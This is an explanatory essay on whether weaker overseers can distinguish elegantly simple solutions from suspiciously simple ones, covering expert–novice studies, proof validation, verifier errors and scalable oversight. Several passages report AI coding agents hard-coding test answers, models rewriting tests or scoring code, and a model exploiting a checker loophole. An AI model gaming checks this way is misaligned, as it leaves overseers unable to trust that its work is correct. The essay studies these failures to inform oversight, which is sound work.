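# Can weaker overseers tell an elegantly simple solution from a suspiciously simple one?

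## What is the difference between elegantly simple and suspiciously simple?

A strong problem-solver, human or machine, sometimes answers a hard question with something very short, such as a formula, a one-line program, or a half-page proof. The answer may be an insight that others missed, or it may be a mistake or a trick that passes the check without solving the problem. Someone who could have solved the problem has a good chance of telling which it is. This is harder for a person or program that could not have solved it but still has to accept or reject the answer. AI safety researchers study this situation because AI systems increasingly produce work beyond the ability of whoever checks it.

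Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the only test is n = 100, for which the correct answer is 5050. One program adds the numbers in a loop, another returns n(n+1)/2, and a third returns 5050 whatever n is. All three pass. The formula and the constant each fit on one line, and an overseer who doesn't know the formula has no reason to prefer either. Testing n = 10 separates them, because the loop and the formula return 55 while the third program still returns 5050.

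This only required the overseer to add ten numbers by hand, which gave them the right answer to one small case without relying on the formula. They did not have to know why the formula works (if you write the list forwards and then backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n+1, so n(n+1) is twice the sum).

The formula is *elegantly simple* because it is short and correct, and it solves the problem that the setter meant. The constant is *suspiciously simple* because it is short in a way that suggests something has gone wrong. An answer can be both, as the formula was until somebody tried n = 10. Elegance depends on how well the answer fits the problem, but whether the answer looks suspicious depends on the particular overseer and their evidence, and the suspicion may prove unfounded.

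### Short, checkable, understandable

"Simple" can mean short to state, quick to check or easy to understand, and even the three programs are simple in different ways. The loop is the longest and the easiest to understand, because it does exactly what the task describes. The formula is short, and any one value takes seconds to work out, but the code doesn't show why it is right. The constant is short and easy to understand, but it is wrong for every n except 100.

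Short answers can be slow to check. "Prime" is a one-word answer to the question whether a ten-digit number has factors, and confirming it by trial division can take more than nine thousand divisions. On the other hand, anyone handed 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051 can confirm them with one multiplication and no idea how to find factors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give factoring as a standard case of verification asymmetry, the difference in effort between checking an answer and finding it. (An object that makes such a cheap check possible is a certificate.)

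Mathematicians seem to mean different things by "elegant" and "simple", although Michael Atiyah held that elegance and simplicity are more or less the same. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 255 mathematicians each rated how well 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read. "Elegant" and "simple" correlated at only 0.15, and "beautiful" and "simple" at 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Simple" was roughly the opposite of "dense", "difficult" and "intricate". So a mathematician who calls a proof simple probably means that it is easy to follow, which is not what earns a proof admiration. Inglis and Aberdein did not check the proofs, so their results show how mathematicians use these words, not whether simple proofs are right more often.

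Ease of understanding also depends on the reader, and readers are imperfect judges of their own understanding. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis had 146 undergraduates read Georg Cantor's short proof that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. The students' ratings of how well they understood it correlated only moderately (0.48) with their scores on a comprehension test. Students who felt they understood the proof rated it as less intricate, and test scores did not help predict those ratings once this feeling was taken into account. An overseer's sense that an answer is simple may therefore come from feeling that they follow it rather than from actually following it.

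### What a suspicious answer can turn out to be

A suspicious short answer that isn't an insight is usually an error, an exploit of a loophole in the check, or a correct answer to an easier problem. All three can occur when the task is to sum the integers from 1 to n.

An error is a simple mistake. For example, a solver might notice that the numbers from 1 to 100 average 50.5, multiply by how many there are, and submit 50.5 × n. The average is only 50.5 when n is 100, so the program passes the test but fails for every other n. A program that just returns 5050 exploits a loophole, because it passes without attempting the problem. A solver might instead solve an easier problem by pairing 1 with n, 2 with n−1 and so on, counting n/2 pairs worth n+1 each, and rounding n/2 down when it is not whole. That program is right for every even n, but for odd n it omits the middle number, which has no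 partner.

| Program | n = 100 | n = 10 | n = 7 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 5050 | 55 | 28 | Correct, longer |
| n(n+1)/2 | 5050 | 55 | 28 | Correct, short |
| 50.5 × n | 5050 | 505 | 353.5 | Error |
| 5050 | 5050 | 5050 | 5050 | Loophole |
| n/2 rounded down, times n+1 | 5050 | 55 | 24 | Solves the even case only |

The even-only program passes n = 10 as well. An overseer who stopped there, pleased at having caught the constant, would have approved it.

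AI coding agents also write programs like these. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents hard programming problems with some of the test cases, and secretly held back up to ten more per problem to serve the same purpose as n = 10. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers to test cases on 2.1% of 145 well-posed problems. On 20.7%, it wrote what Gabor and colleagues class as heuristic solutions, such as a program that searches exhaustively on small inputs and returns a fixed value on large ones. Three of these heuristic solutions also passed the hidden tests. OpenAI's Codex did each of these things on 0.7% of problems. Later Anthropic models gamed the tests less often on the same problems, though Gabor and colleagues cannot rule out that the behaviour has moved to harder ones.

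Loopholes can also lie outside the answer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models raising their scores by rewriting the tests or the scoring code, or by obtaining the answer that the scoring code compared theirs with.

The program that returns 5050 may not have broken any rule. The *specification* is the written statement, test or rule against which an overseer checks an output. Here it might in practice be only the n = 100 test, which the constant passes. NIST, the US standards agency, says in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether it breaks an explicit rule. That seems right, but an overseer who has only the specification, and no independent grasp of what the evaluator wanted, cannot apply this standard.

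### Two ways to be wrong

An *overseer* is a person or model that must accept or reject another system's output. A *weaker overseer* could not reliably have produced the output itself, and the *capability gap* is how far its ability on the task falls short of the system's. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of this gap. In the sum example, the gap is narrow because the overseer can add. If the gap were so wide that the overseer could not work out even one small case, 55 and 5050 would look equally good to it.

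Whatever the gap, an overseer can go wrong in two directions.

| | The output solves the problem | The output does not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | Correct acceptance (approving the formula) | **False acceptance** (approving 5050) |
| **Overseer rejects** | **False rejection** (turning down the formula) | Correct rejection (turning down 5050) |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an overseer tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, an overseer who approves everything gives the correct verdict 90 times, and so does one who rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. Researchers often report *balanced accuracy* instead, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The first overseer scores 50% on this measure and the second about 94%. But balanced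 accuracy still combines both kinds of mistake into one number. An overseer who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones scores 75%, and so does one who accepts 60% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones.

Real checkers err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to score language models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a rule that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Such rules often reject correct answers because of formatting. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

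The two mistakes also seem to have different causes. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions. False rejections were more common on harder problems, where the checking model tended to work out its own answer first, get it wrong, and then mark down a correct solution for disagreeing. False acceptances were more common with stronger solvers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models' wrong answers often contained obvious contradictions, while strong models' wrong answers were internally consistent. The models tested are fairly old and mostly small, so the percentages will not carry over to current ones. But a weaker overseer typically faces hard problems and a strong solver at once, and so is prone to both mistakes.

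### Why the question matters for AI

Developers use overseers' verdicts both to train models and to decide which to release. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. A false acceptance therefore makes similar wrong answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its rate of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. False rejections mostly do less damage, slowing learning and lowering the model's final performance.

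*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during such training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors that the checker accepts. Detecting them requires further information, from audits, about which answers are correct. Similarly, in the sum example, a log of passes at n = 100 looks identical for the formula and for the constant.

Audits need an auditor who can tell the difference, which is the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, known as *scalable oversight*. In a LessWrong post, Ansh points out that ordinary machine learning relies heavily on the people who label the data being more capable than the model that learns from them. Ansh describes two responses. One is to strengthen the overseer, often by having the AI system help with the checking, in the hope that checking is easier than doing.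 The other is to accept weak labels and try to make the strong model generalise correctly from them. Ansh also divides tasks into those people can do, those they can only evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate, but warns against reading this as a ranking by difficulty. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, and easier to evaluate only because people have put more work into it.

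The gap is widening in practice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using proposed scalable oversight methods in production.

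Evidence on how well weaker overseers do comes from three sources. Psychologists and education researchers have studied what experts and novices see in a solution. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when an answer is easier to check than to find, and what a successful check guarantees. AI researchers have run experiments in which weaker people and models judge or train stronger models on questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

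## How do experts and novices judge a short solution?

Experts and novices classify a problem differently even before they see an answer to it. The best-known evidence is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), a study in which eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook mechanics problems into groups by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not solve the problems first.

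The undergraduates mostly sorted the problems by the objects in them, and the PhD students by the physical law that would solve them. One problem involved a block on a slope. Seven of the eight undergraduates put it with another problem about a block on a slope, while six of the eight PhD students put it with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. The PhD students took longer on the first pass, about 45 seconds per problem against 30 for the undergraduates.

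Chi and colleagues then wrote new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. In one pair, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. In one version, the solver has to find the tension in the rope, a question about forces. In the other, the solver has to find how fast the man hits the ground, a question about energy. A student who had taken one mechanics course put both in a group he described as "Always a block of some mass hanging down". This is only one student, but his mistake suggests how an overseer could approve a sound method applied to the wrong question.

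Another of their problems shows how a misreading can produce a short wrong answer. The task is to find a spring's maximum compression when someone drops a block onto it. A physicist thinking aloud suspected after the first phrase that energy would be conserved, and finished by equating the block's potential energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. A student with an A in basic mechanics instead thought of the formulas Mg, for the force of gravity on a block of mass M, and kx, for the force from a spring of stiffness k compressed by x. The student set these equal because both were forces.

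That gives x = Mg/k, which looks respectable and is shorter than the right answer, but leaves out the height of the drop. Suppose the block weighs 10 newtons, the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and the block starts 1.2 metres above the spring. The student's formula gives a compression of 10 centimetres, while conservation of energy gives 60. The student has in effect solved an easier problem, which is where the block would eventually come to rest. An overseer who couldn't do the energy calculation might still notice that a longer fall should compress the spring more.

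Novices seem to notice the important words in a problem, but experts also infer things the problem doesn't state. When Chi and colleagues asked eight graduate students and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. But the experts also described problems in terms such as "before and after situation", a phrase that appears nowhere in the problem but helps a physicist see which law to try.

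### How sharp is the divide?

Eight people per group is a small sample, and a much larger study found less clear-cut results. Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, gave 25 mechanics problems to 403 introductory students, 21 physics graduate students and seven faculty members. They counted a category as good only if it was based on a physical principle. On the same set of problems, students in a calculus-based course put an average of 34.4% into good categories, compared with 18.7% for students in an algebra-based course.

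These averages are low, but the students varied widely, and many in the calculus-based course did as well as some of the graduate students. The graduate students did much worse than the faculty. Since Chi and colleagues' experts were graduate students, their study probably compared two groups that overlapped in skill, within a much wider range. Mason and Singh's students also relied less on objects. Half of the 1981 undergraduates had a category for inclined planes, compared with about a fifth of the newer students who were given the seven surviving original problems. This might be because the earlier volunteers had finished their course and forgotten some of it, or because the rest of the problems were different.

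Appearances can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether pairs of mechanics problems had similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on the underlying principles but still did clearly worse when surface similarities interfered.

Elegance was a poor marker of expertise. Some of the 1981 problems can be solved with either forces or energy, and Chi and colleagues classified each of these by the principle that their assistant, an engineering student, thought gave the "simplest or most elegant solution". When Mason and Singh asked several physics faculty members whether elegance was a fair criterion, the faculty members disagreed, and many held that any correct method was expert-like. Mason and Singh decided not to repeat that part of the study. If physicists cannot agree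 that an elegant solution shows more expertise than a clumsy one, an overseer shouldn't infer much about a solver's expertise from which one the solver chooses.

### Why experts can skip steps

A short solution often leaves out steps that its author considers obvious. Research on chess suggests where that sense of the obvious comes from. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild them from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong club player eight and a beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

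So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon attribute the master's advantage to chunks, which are common groups of pieces that a player learns to recognise over years of play. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but for a master each item can be a chunk of four or five pieces. The sample was only three players, although the results matched earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later study, supports the idea of chunks and reports that masters' chunks were considerably larger than the 1973 experiment had suggested.

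De Groot had also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. Someone watching a master choose a strong move with little visible analysis might reasonably wonder whether the master had thought about it at all.

The same thing happens within a solution in geometry. In one problem, a line from corner B of triangle ABC meets side AC at a right angle at point D and cuts the angle at B in half. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC, and the full proof has seven steps. Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, recorded a skilled solver who had a plan after 13 seconds and two inferences. He saw that the angles on both sides of D were right angles, then that the two smaller triangles were congruent, and announced that he was done before he looked at what he was supposed to prove.

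He could do this because congruent triangles match in every respect, so he probably had the answer whatever the question was. Koedinger and Anderson think that skilled solvers store familiar figures together with the facts about them, and know which few facts are enough to prove the rest. For example, if two triangles share a side, showing that the angles at each end of that side match is enough. A solver who recognises the figure can check those two facts and infer the others, while a novice who doesn't recognise it has to go through the definitions and theorems one at a time.

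The *legibility* of a solution, meaning how easily a given reader can follow and check it, therefore depends on which patterns the reader already knows. The solver in the experiment then explained his plan, and the other skilled solvers also filled in the steps they had skipped. A two-step argument that its author can expand to seven steps looks the same on paper as one with no further reasoning behind it. One way for an overseer to tell them apart is to ask for the missing steps, though the overseer still has to judge the steps the author supplies.

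Learned patterns may help less with something new. The master in Chase and Simon's experiment complained about positions that looked "unreasonable", and found it hard to get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange. The experiment measured memory rather than judgement, so it doesn't show whether experts misjudge unfamiliar solutions. But a short solution that everyone else has missed is likely to be unfamiliar, so an expert's first impression may be least reliable for such a solution.

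### Checking a short proof

Judging a proof is the closest task in this literature to the overseer's, because the reader has to accept or reject an argument that may be wrong. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates majoring in mathematics or mathematics education to judge four short arguments for the same theorem, only one of which was a proof. Working without help, the students did no better than chance.

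The theorem in Weber (2008) is that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It is easy to write a short, bad argument for this: 3 divides n times n, so 3 divides n. The conclusion is true, but the argument leaves out the reason the step is valid, which is that 3 is prime. With 4 in place of 3, the same argument leads to a false conclusion, since 4 divides 36, which is 6², but does not divide 6.

Another bad argument starts by supposing that n = 3m. Then n² = 9m², which is divisible by 3. Every step is correct, but the argument proves the converse, which is easier, that if 3 divides n then 3 divides n². Undergraduates sometimes accept arguments of this kind, and some have admitted afterwards that they did not read the theorem before trying to follow the proof.

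The students in Selden and Selden's study tended to focus on surface features such as algebraic notation and calculations. Some also gave weight to errors in a part of one argument that had no bearing on whether it was a proof. An overseer who reads this way can reject good arguments over harmless slips and accept bad ones because their algebra is tidy.

In later work, Keith Weber found that few of the successful undergraduates he studied thought checking examples could prove a theorem, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. They apparently knew what a proof should look like but could not tell whether a particular one worked.

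Short proofs are hard to judge partly because checking a proof can take more work than reading it. Selden and Selden call checking whether an argument really is a proof "validation", and point out that it is often much longer and more complex than the written text. The reader may have to recall definitions, construct small proofs and supply whatever the author left out. A half-page proof can require several pages of this work, so a reader who goes only by its length will underestimate the task.

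In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they checked purported proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features than the mathematicians did. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, especially where the proof left a justification unstated, according to an account published by Oxford University Press (2016).

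Those back-and-forth movements make sense because, when a justification is missing, the reader has to notice that the line needs one, work out what the author had in mind, and decide whether it is sound. In the argument about 3 and n², noticing is most of the difficulty. Anyone who asks why 3 must divide n has a good chance of thinking of a number for which the same step fails.

Mathematicians' own descriptions of how they check proofs are less dependable. Several mathematicians in Weber's 2008 study said they first read through a proof to get the big picture and then went back for the details, but none of them did this in the sessions he recorded. The mathematicians he observed sometimes dealt with gaps by trying examples or arguing informally instead of proving the missing step. The overseer in the previous section did roughly the same by working out the sum for n = 10, which could have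 shown that a step was wrong but couldn't prove that it was right.

### When mathematicians disagree

Selden and Selden assumed, without testing it, that mathematicians agree unusually often about which arguments are valid. Weber tested this by asking eight research mathematicians to judge the same four arguments. All eight agreed on two of the arguments, one dissented on the third, and two dissented on the fourth, so 29 of the 32 verdicts matched the majority. The mathematicians did far better than the students, but these were short arguments about elementary number theory, and one might have expected no dissent at all.

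A larger study in 2013 by Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock found more disagreement. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians were split, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it usually still did so after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that mathematicians differ over how much a proof may leave out, and that those who accepted the argument had not merely overlooked something.

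Selden and Selden would probably reply that a survey doesn't capture how mathematicians settle disagreements about a proof. In their experience, the two mathematicians go through the proof together, expanding it until they either agree on the longer version or find a mistake that neither can repair. That seems fair, since the participants in these studies gave their verdicts alone. Still, most of those who accepted the calculus argument had heard the objection and not changed their minds, so discussion may not always lead to agreement. For short proofs in particular, an overseer may need to decide in advance how many gaps to tolerate, since otherwise two competent checkers can return opposite verdicts even when neither has misread anything.

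The mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's survey were hardly more likely to call a simple proof beautiful than a complicated one, so admiration is not much help in judging a short solution.

### When people trust a simple answer

People who cannot check an answer judge it by other features, including its simplicity. In 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms, which could come from one disease or from two together. In her first experiment, 96% chose the single disease, according to Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*.

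This preference makes some sense when people don't know how common the diseases are. But it persisted when Lombrozo gave people each disease's frequency, which was enough to work out that the two-disease explanation was more likely. Only very strong evidence overcame it. People chose the two-disease explanation when she told them outright that it was more probable. Participants who preferred a simple but unlikely explanation also overestimated how often its disease had appeared among the cases they had seen. An overseer with the same habit would remember the evidence for a simple solution as stronger than it was, making a mistaken verdict harder to correct.

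Pacer and Lombrozo then asked what people count as simple. Suppose somebody has insomnia and has lost their appetite. Depression may have caused both, or they may have arisen separately. The explanation with depression involves three conditions instead of two, but it leaves only one unexplained. Across four experiments with fictional diseases, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total number.

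The same may be true of solutions, although nobody in these experiments judged one. The program that adds the numbers in a loop is longer than the formula n(n+1)/2, but the reader has to take less on trust. Adding the argument that each pair sums to n+1 makes the formula's presentation longer but explains why it works, so by this measure the solution becomes simpler.

The preference for simplicity also extends to ways of getting things done. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison ran seven experiments in which 2,820 participants read about simple and complex methods for producing an outcome. Some judged how well each method explained the outcome, and others judged how appealing it was as a way to produce it. According to the study's abstract, people favoured simple methods when they had no statistics on how reliable or widespread the causes were, but the preference often shrank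 and even reversed when they had that information. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes the results more broadly, saying that people consistently favoured the simpler option.

### When people trust a complicated answer

Other experiments point the opposite way. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2004) studied what they called the effort heuristic by asking people to rate a poem. Those told that the poet had spent 18 hours on it rated it more highly than those told it took four. They found similar effects with paintings and with medieval armour, where reported effort mattered more when the quality was harder to see. Replications have had mixed results, so the effect may not be large or dependable.

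Kimmo Eriksson (2012) found that irrelevant mathematics can impress people too. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the abstracts of two research papers, one of which had an added sentence containing a meaningless equation. People with degrees in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the research more highly when the equation was included, but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Inglis and Alcock describe a similar result from schools, where pupils expected a teacher to give algebraic arguments the best marks even when the algebra was nonsense.

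People may expect an answer to be about as complicated as they think the problem is, which would reconcile these findings. Jonathan Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer (2020) call this complexity matching. They found that people prefer complex explanations for complex events and simple ones for simple events. If the same is true of solutions, someone who thinks a hard problem is easy will be comfortable with a short wrong answer, and someone who thinks an easy problem is hard will be suspicious of a short right one.

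The physics student with the dropped block fits this rather well. He saw a spring and gravity, so equating two formulas would have looked to him like about the right amount of physics. A reader who recognised that the block's motion mattered would have expected more. This is only an illustration, since Chi and colleagues did not ask the student how complicated he thought the answer should be.

Complexity matching does not explain the other results equally well. It would predict that Lombrozo's participants preferred one cause, because the two symptoms they had to account for are not a complicated event. But Sehl and colleagues changed people's preferences by telling them how reliable the causes were, without making the outcome any more complicated. Kruger's participants rated the same poem regardless of how long they were told its author had spent on it. And if the equation in Eriksson's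 abstracts worked by matching the apparent difficulty of the research, it is odd that people with scientific training were not swayed by it.

A better reading of the evidence might be that people fall back on simplicity, effort and mathematical notation when they have little else to go on. That would explain why statistics weakened the preference for simple causes, why reported effort mattered more when quality was hard to see, and why training protected people from being swayed by the equation. Complexity matching would then be another fallback, and probably the most important one for short solutions, because it makes the verdict depend on how complex the overseer thinks the problem is. This reading doesn't easily explain Lombrozo's finding that people leaned towards the simple explanation even when they were shown the frequencies. Perhaps people rely less on these fallbacks only when the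 other evidence is easy to use.

Most of this research is some way from overseeing solutions:

| Research | What people judged | Could a judgement be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Lombrozo; Pacer and Lombrozo | Explanations of symptoms | Yes, where people had information on frequencies |
| Sehl, Friedman and Denison | Explanations and methods | Partly, where people had statistics on the causes |
| Lim and Oppenheimer | Explanations of events | No |
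| Kruger and colleagues | Poems, paintings and armour | No, there is no correct rating |
| Eriksson | Abstracts of research papers | Yes, because the equation was meaningless |
| Selden and Selden; Inglis and Alcock | Purported proofs | Yes, some arguments were invalid |

Among the studies of preference, Sehl and colleagues' experiments used the material most like solutions, since participants chose between methods of producing an outcome. But participants did not have to find a hidden flaw in either method, so their preference for simple methods that work doesn't show that they would approve simple methods that fail. The experiments are good evidence of what people prefer when they can't check, but they give no basis for estimating how often a weaker overseer would accept a wrong short answer or reject a right one.

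The proof studies do include flawed solutions, but students seem to struggle with them because they attend to notation instead of logic, and there is no clear sign that brevity misled them. A much more informative experiment would vary the length of right and wrong solutions separately and ask people beforehand how hard they think the problem is.

### Why an expert might keep advice simple

A person giving a simple answer may have reasons to keep it simple. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) offers an economic model in which simple advice protects an expert's reputation because it reveals nothing about their competence.

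In the model, an expert advises somebody on whether to take an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. Simple advice is "take the action". Complex advice adds a condition, such as taking a medicine only if a certain symptom appears. The condition helps predict whether the action is good only if the expert is competent. Neither person knows whether the expert is competent, and the advisee doesn't know which conditions to consider unless the expert mentions them.

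Simple advice is right half the time, whether or not the expert is competent. Complex advice from an incompetent expert is also right half the time, but from a competent expert it is right with probability 0.5 + 2σ, where σ, the covariance between the condition and the action being good, is at most 0.25. The outcome of complex advice is therefore evidence of whether the expert is competent.

Suppose σ is 0.2 and the advisee initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is competent. A competent expert's complex advice is then right 90% of the time. If the advice proves right, Bayes' rule raises the advisee's estimate to about 64%. If it proves wrong, the estimate falls to about 17%. After simple advice, the estimate stays at 50% whether the advice proves right or wrong.

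Complex advice is better for the advisee here, since it is right 70% of the time on average, against 50% for simple advice. The expert includes the condition if they would gain at least as much from being thought more competent as they would lose from being thought less competent. If they would lose more than they would gain, they may leave it out even though they want the advisee to choose well. In one of Davies's examples, an expert with a 25% chance of being competent leaves the condition out once reputation matters more than about three times as much as the advisee getting it right.

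If the expert earns a wage only when the advisee's opinion of them stays above some threshold, the advisee can get more useful advice by setting the threshold so low that the expert is sure to be paid, or so high that they are sure not to be. Either way, a wrong answer no longer affects the expert's wage. An overseer who punishes every visible error may similarly encourage solvers to leave out details that would expose their errors.

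The model is about advice without conditions, which can be very different from a short solution. The formula n(n+1)/2 for the sum of the first n numbers is short, but it gives a value for every n, and each value is a chance for the overseer to catch an error. The program from the previous section that works only for even n is a closer match to the model. If it is submitted with the words "for even n", the overseer knows exactly where to look. Without those words the submission is shorter, and an overseer who doesn't know that odd numbers are a separate case has no particular reason to try one.

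## Is it a warning sign when the answer to a hard problem is short?

On 30 November 2025, members of an online forum for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify, heard that an AI system had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem, number 124 in an online collection of Erdős's problems, had been open for almost 30 years. Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had found a very short proof and written it in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the forum whether this was a big deal.

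Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and advocate of Lean, first wanted confirmation that the Lean statement matched what Erdős had asked and that nobody had already solved the problem. He also pointed out how short the solution was, and said that most interesting problems in mathematics are unlikely to have very short solutions. He wasn't calling the proof wrong, but if he is right about length, a short solution is some evidence that the problem was easier than people believed or that the solver answered a different one.

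### The easier of two problems

Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, confirmed that the proof was correct. He also said that the problem was about as hard as a competition question, and that Aristotle had solved the easier of the two versions Erdős posed.

Both versions start with a few whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of these numbers, using each power at most once. The fractions 1/(d−1), one for each starting number d, must add up to at least 1, as they do for 3, 4 and 7 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states both versions in Lean. The easier one lets you use d⁰, which is 1. The harder one rules out 1, and sometimes other small powers, and requires that no factor greater than 1 divides all the starting numbers.

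Allowing the 1s makes the problem easy. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, says that if such a list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, you can make every positive whole number by adding entries from the list. If the next entry is x, the powers of d already on the list add up to at least (x−1)/(d−1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding these amounts for all the starting numbers gives at least x−1, because the fractions 1/(d−1) add up to at least 1. So the list always meets the criterion. Without the 1s, the list starts at 3 and the criterion doesn't apply.

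The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic tried Aristotle on the problem. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it. He also noted, as a reason for doubt, that Erdős and three colleagues had studied the harder version in 1996 without mentioning the easy argument, so they may have missed it. The proof is elegantly simple if Erdős meant the easier version. Otherwise, Aristotle correctly solved an easier problem than the one he intended, and Lean could not have detected this because it checks a proof only against the statement it is given.

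Buzzard supported his remark with a theorem of logic. For any number B, some provable statement has no proof shorter than B times its own length. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. James Hanson replied that the theorem only guarantees such statements exist, and the known examples are artificial. The theorem does not show that the problems mathematicians care about need long proofs, and nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's last theorem. Hanson's objection seems right, although he too thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written this problem down wrong. Buzzard's claim has to rest on experience of which problems have had short solutions, and that experience comes from the solutions people have found.

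### What an expert sees in 140 lines

A short proof got a much harsher reception on the same forum four months earlier. Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, reported that someone claimed to have proved the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Sweeney was sceptical and thought the proof looked pretty short, but lacked the experience to check it.

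Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang replied that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible and that its description looked machine-written. Other members soon found more concrete faults. The statement did not exclude zero, and halving zero always gives zero, so the claim as written was false and no proof of it, however long, could be correct. One calculation required 2 to be at most 3/2. After they fixed the file's references to Lean's library, Lean reported 32 errors, which suggests that the author had never successfully run it.

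Rothgang's verdict depended on knowing roughly how long a Lean proof of such a hard result should be. Sweeney couldn't have judged that, but could have tried zero, which requires only the rule for even numbers. Running the file requires no mathematics. The expert checked length first because it was the quickest cue, but the evidence that settled the matter was easier for a weaker overseer to use.

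A 2008 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, describes a more careful version of the same instinct. Aaronson wanted to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. Shortness is not among his ten signs, and one sign is that a paper spends too much space on standard material. But the last sign is that the techniques seem "too wimpy" for the problem. Aaronson compares this to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and announces that you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you are probably in Chinatown, because a twenty-minute drive can't take you across an ocean.

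This is a better test than length because a short proof can use a very powerful earlier theorem, and a long one can consist of fifty pages of rearranged elementary formulas. It is also harder for the overseer to use, because they have to know what the techniques can do. Aaronson calls it the hardest of the ten signs to apply, though often the decisive one. A commenter thought that the correct 2002 paper giving a fast and fully reliable test for prime numbers showed this sign and two others. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had tried it before.

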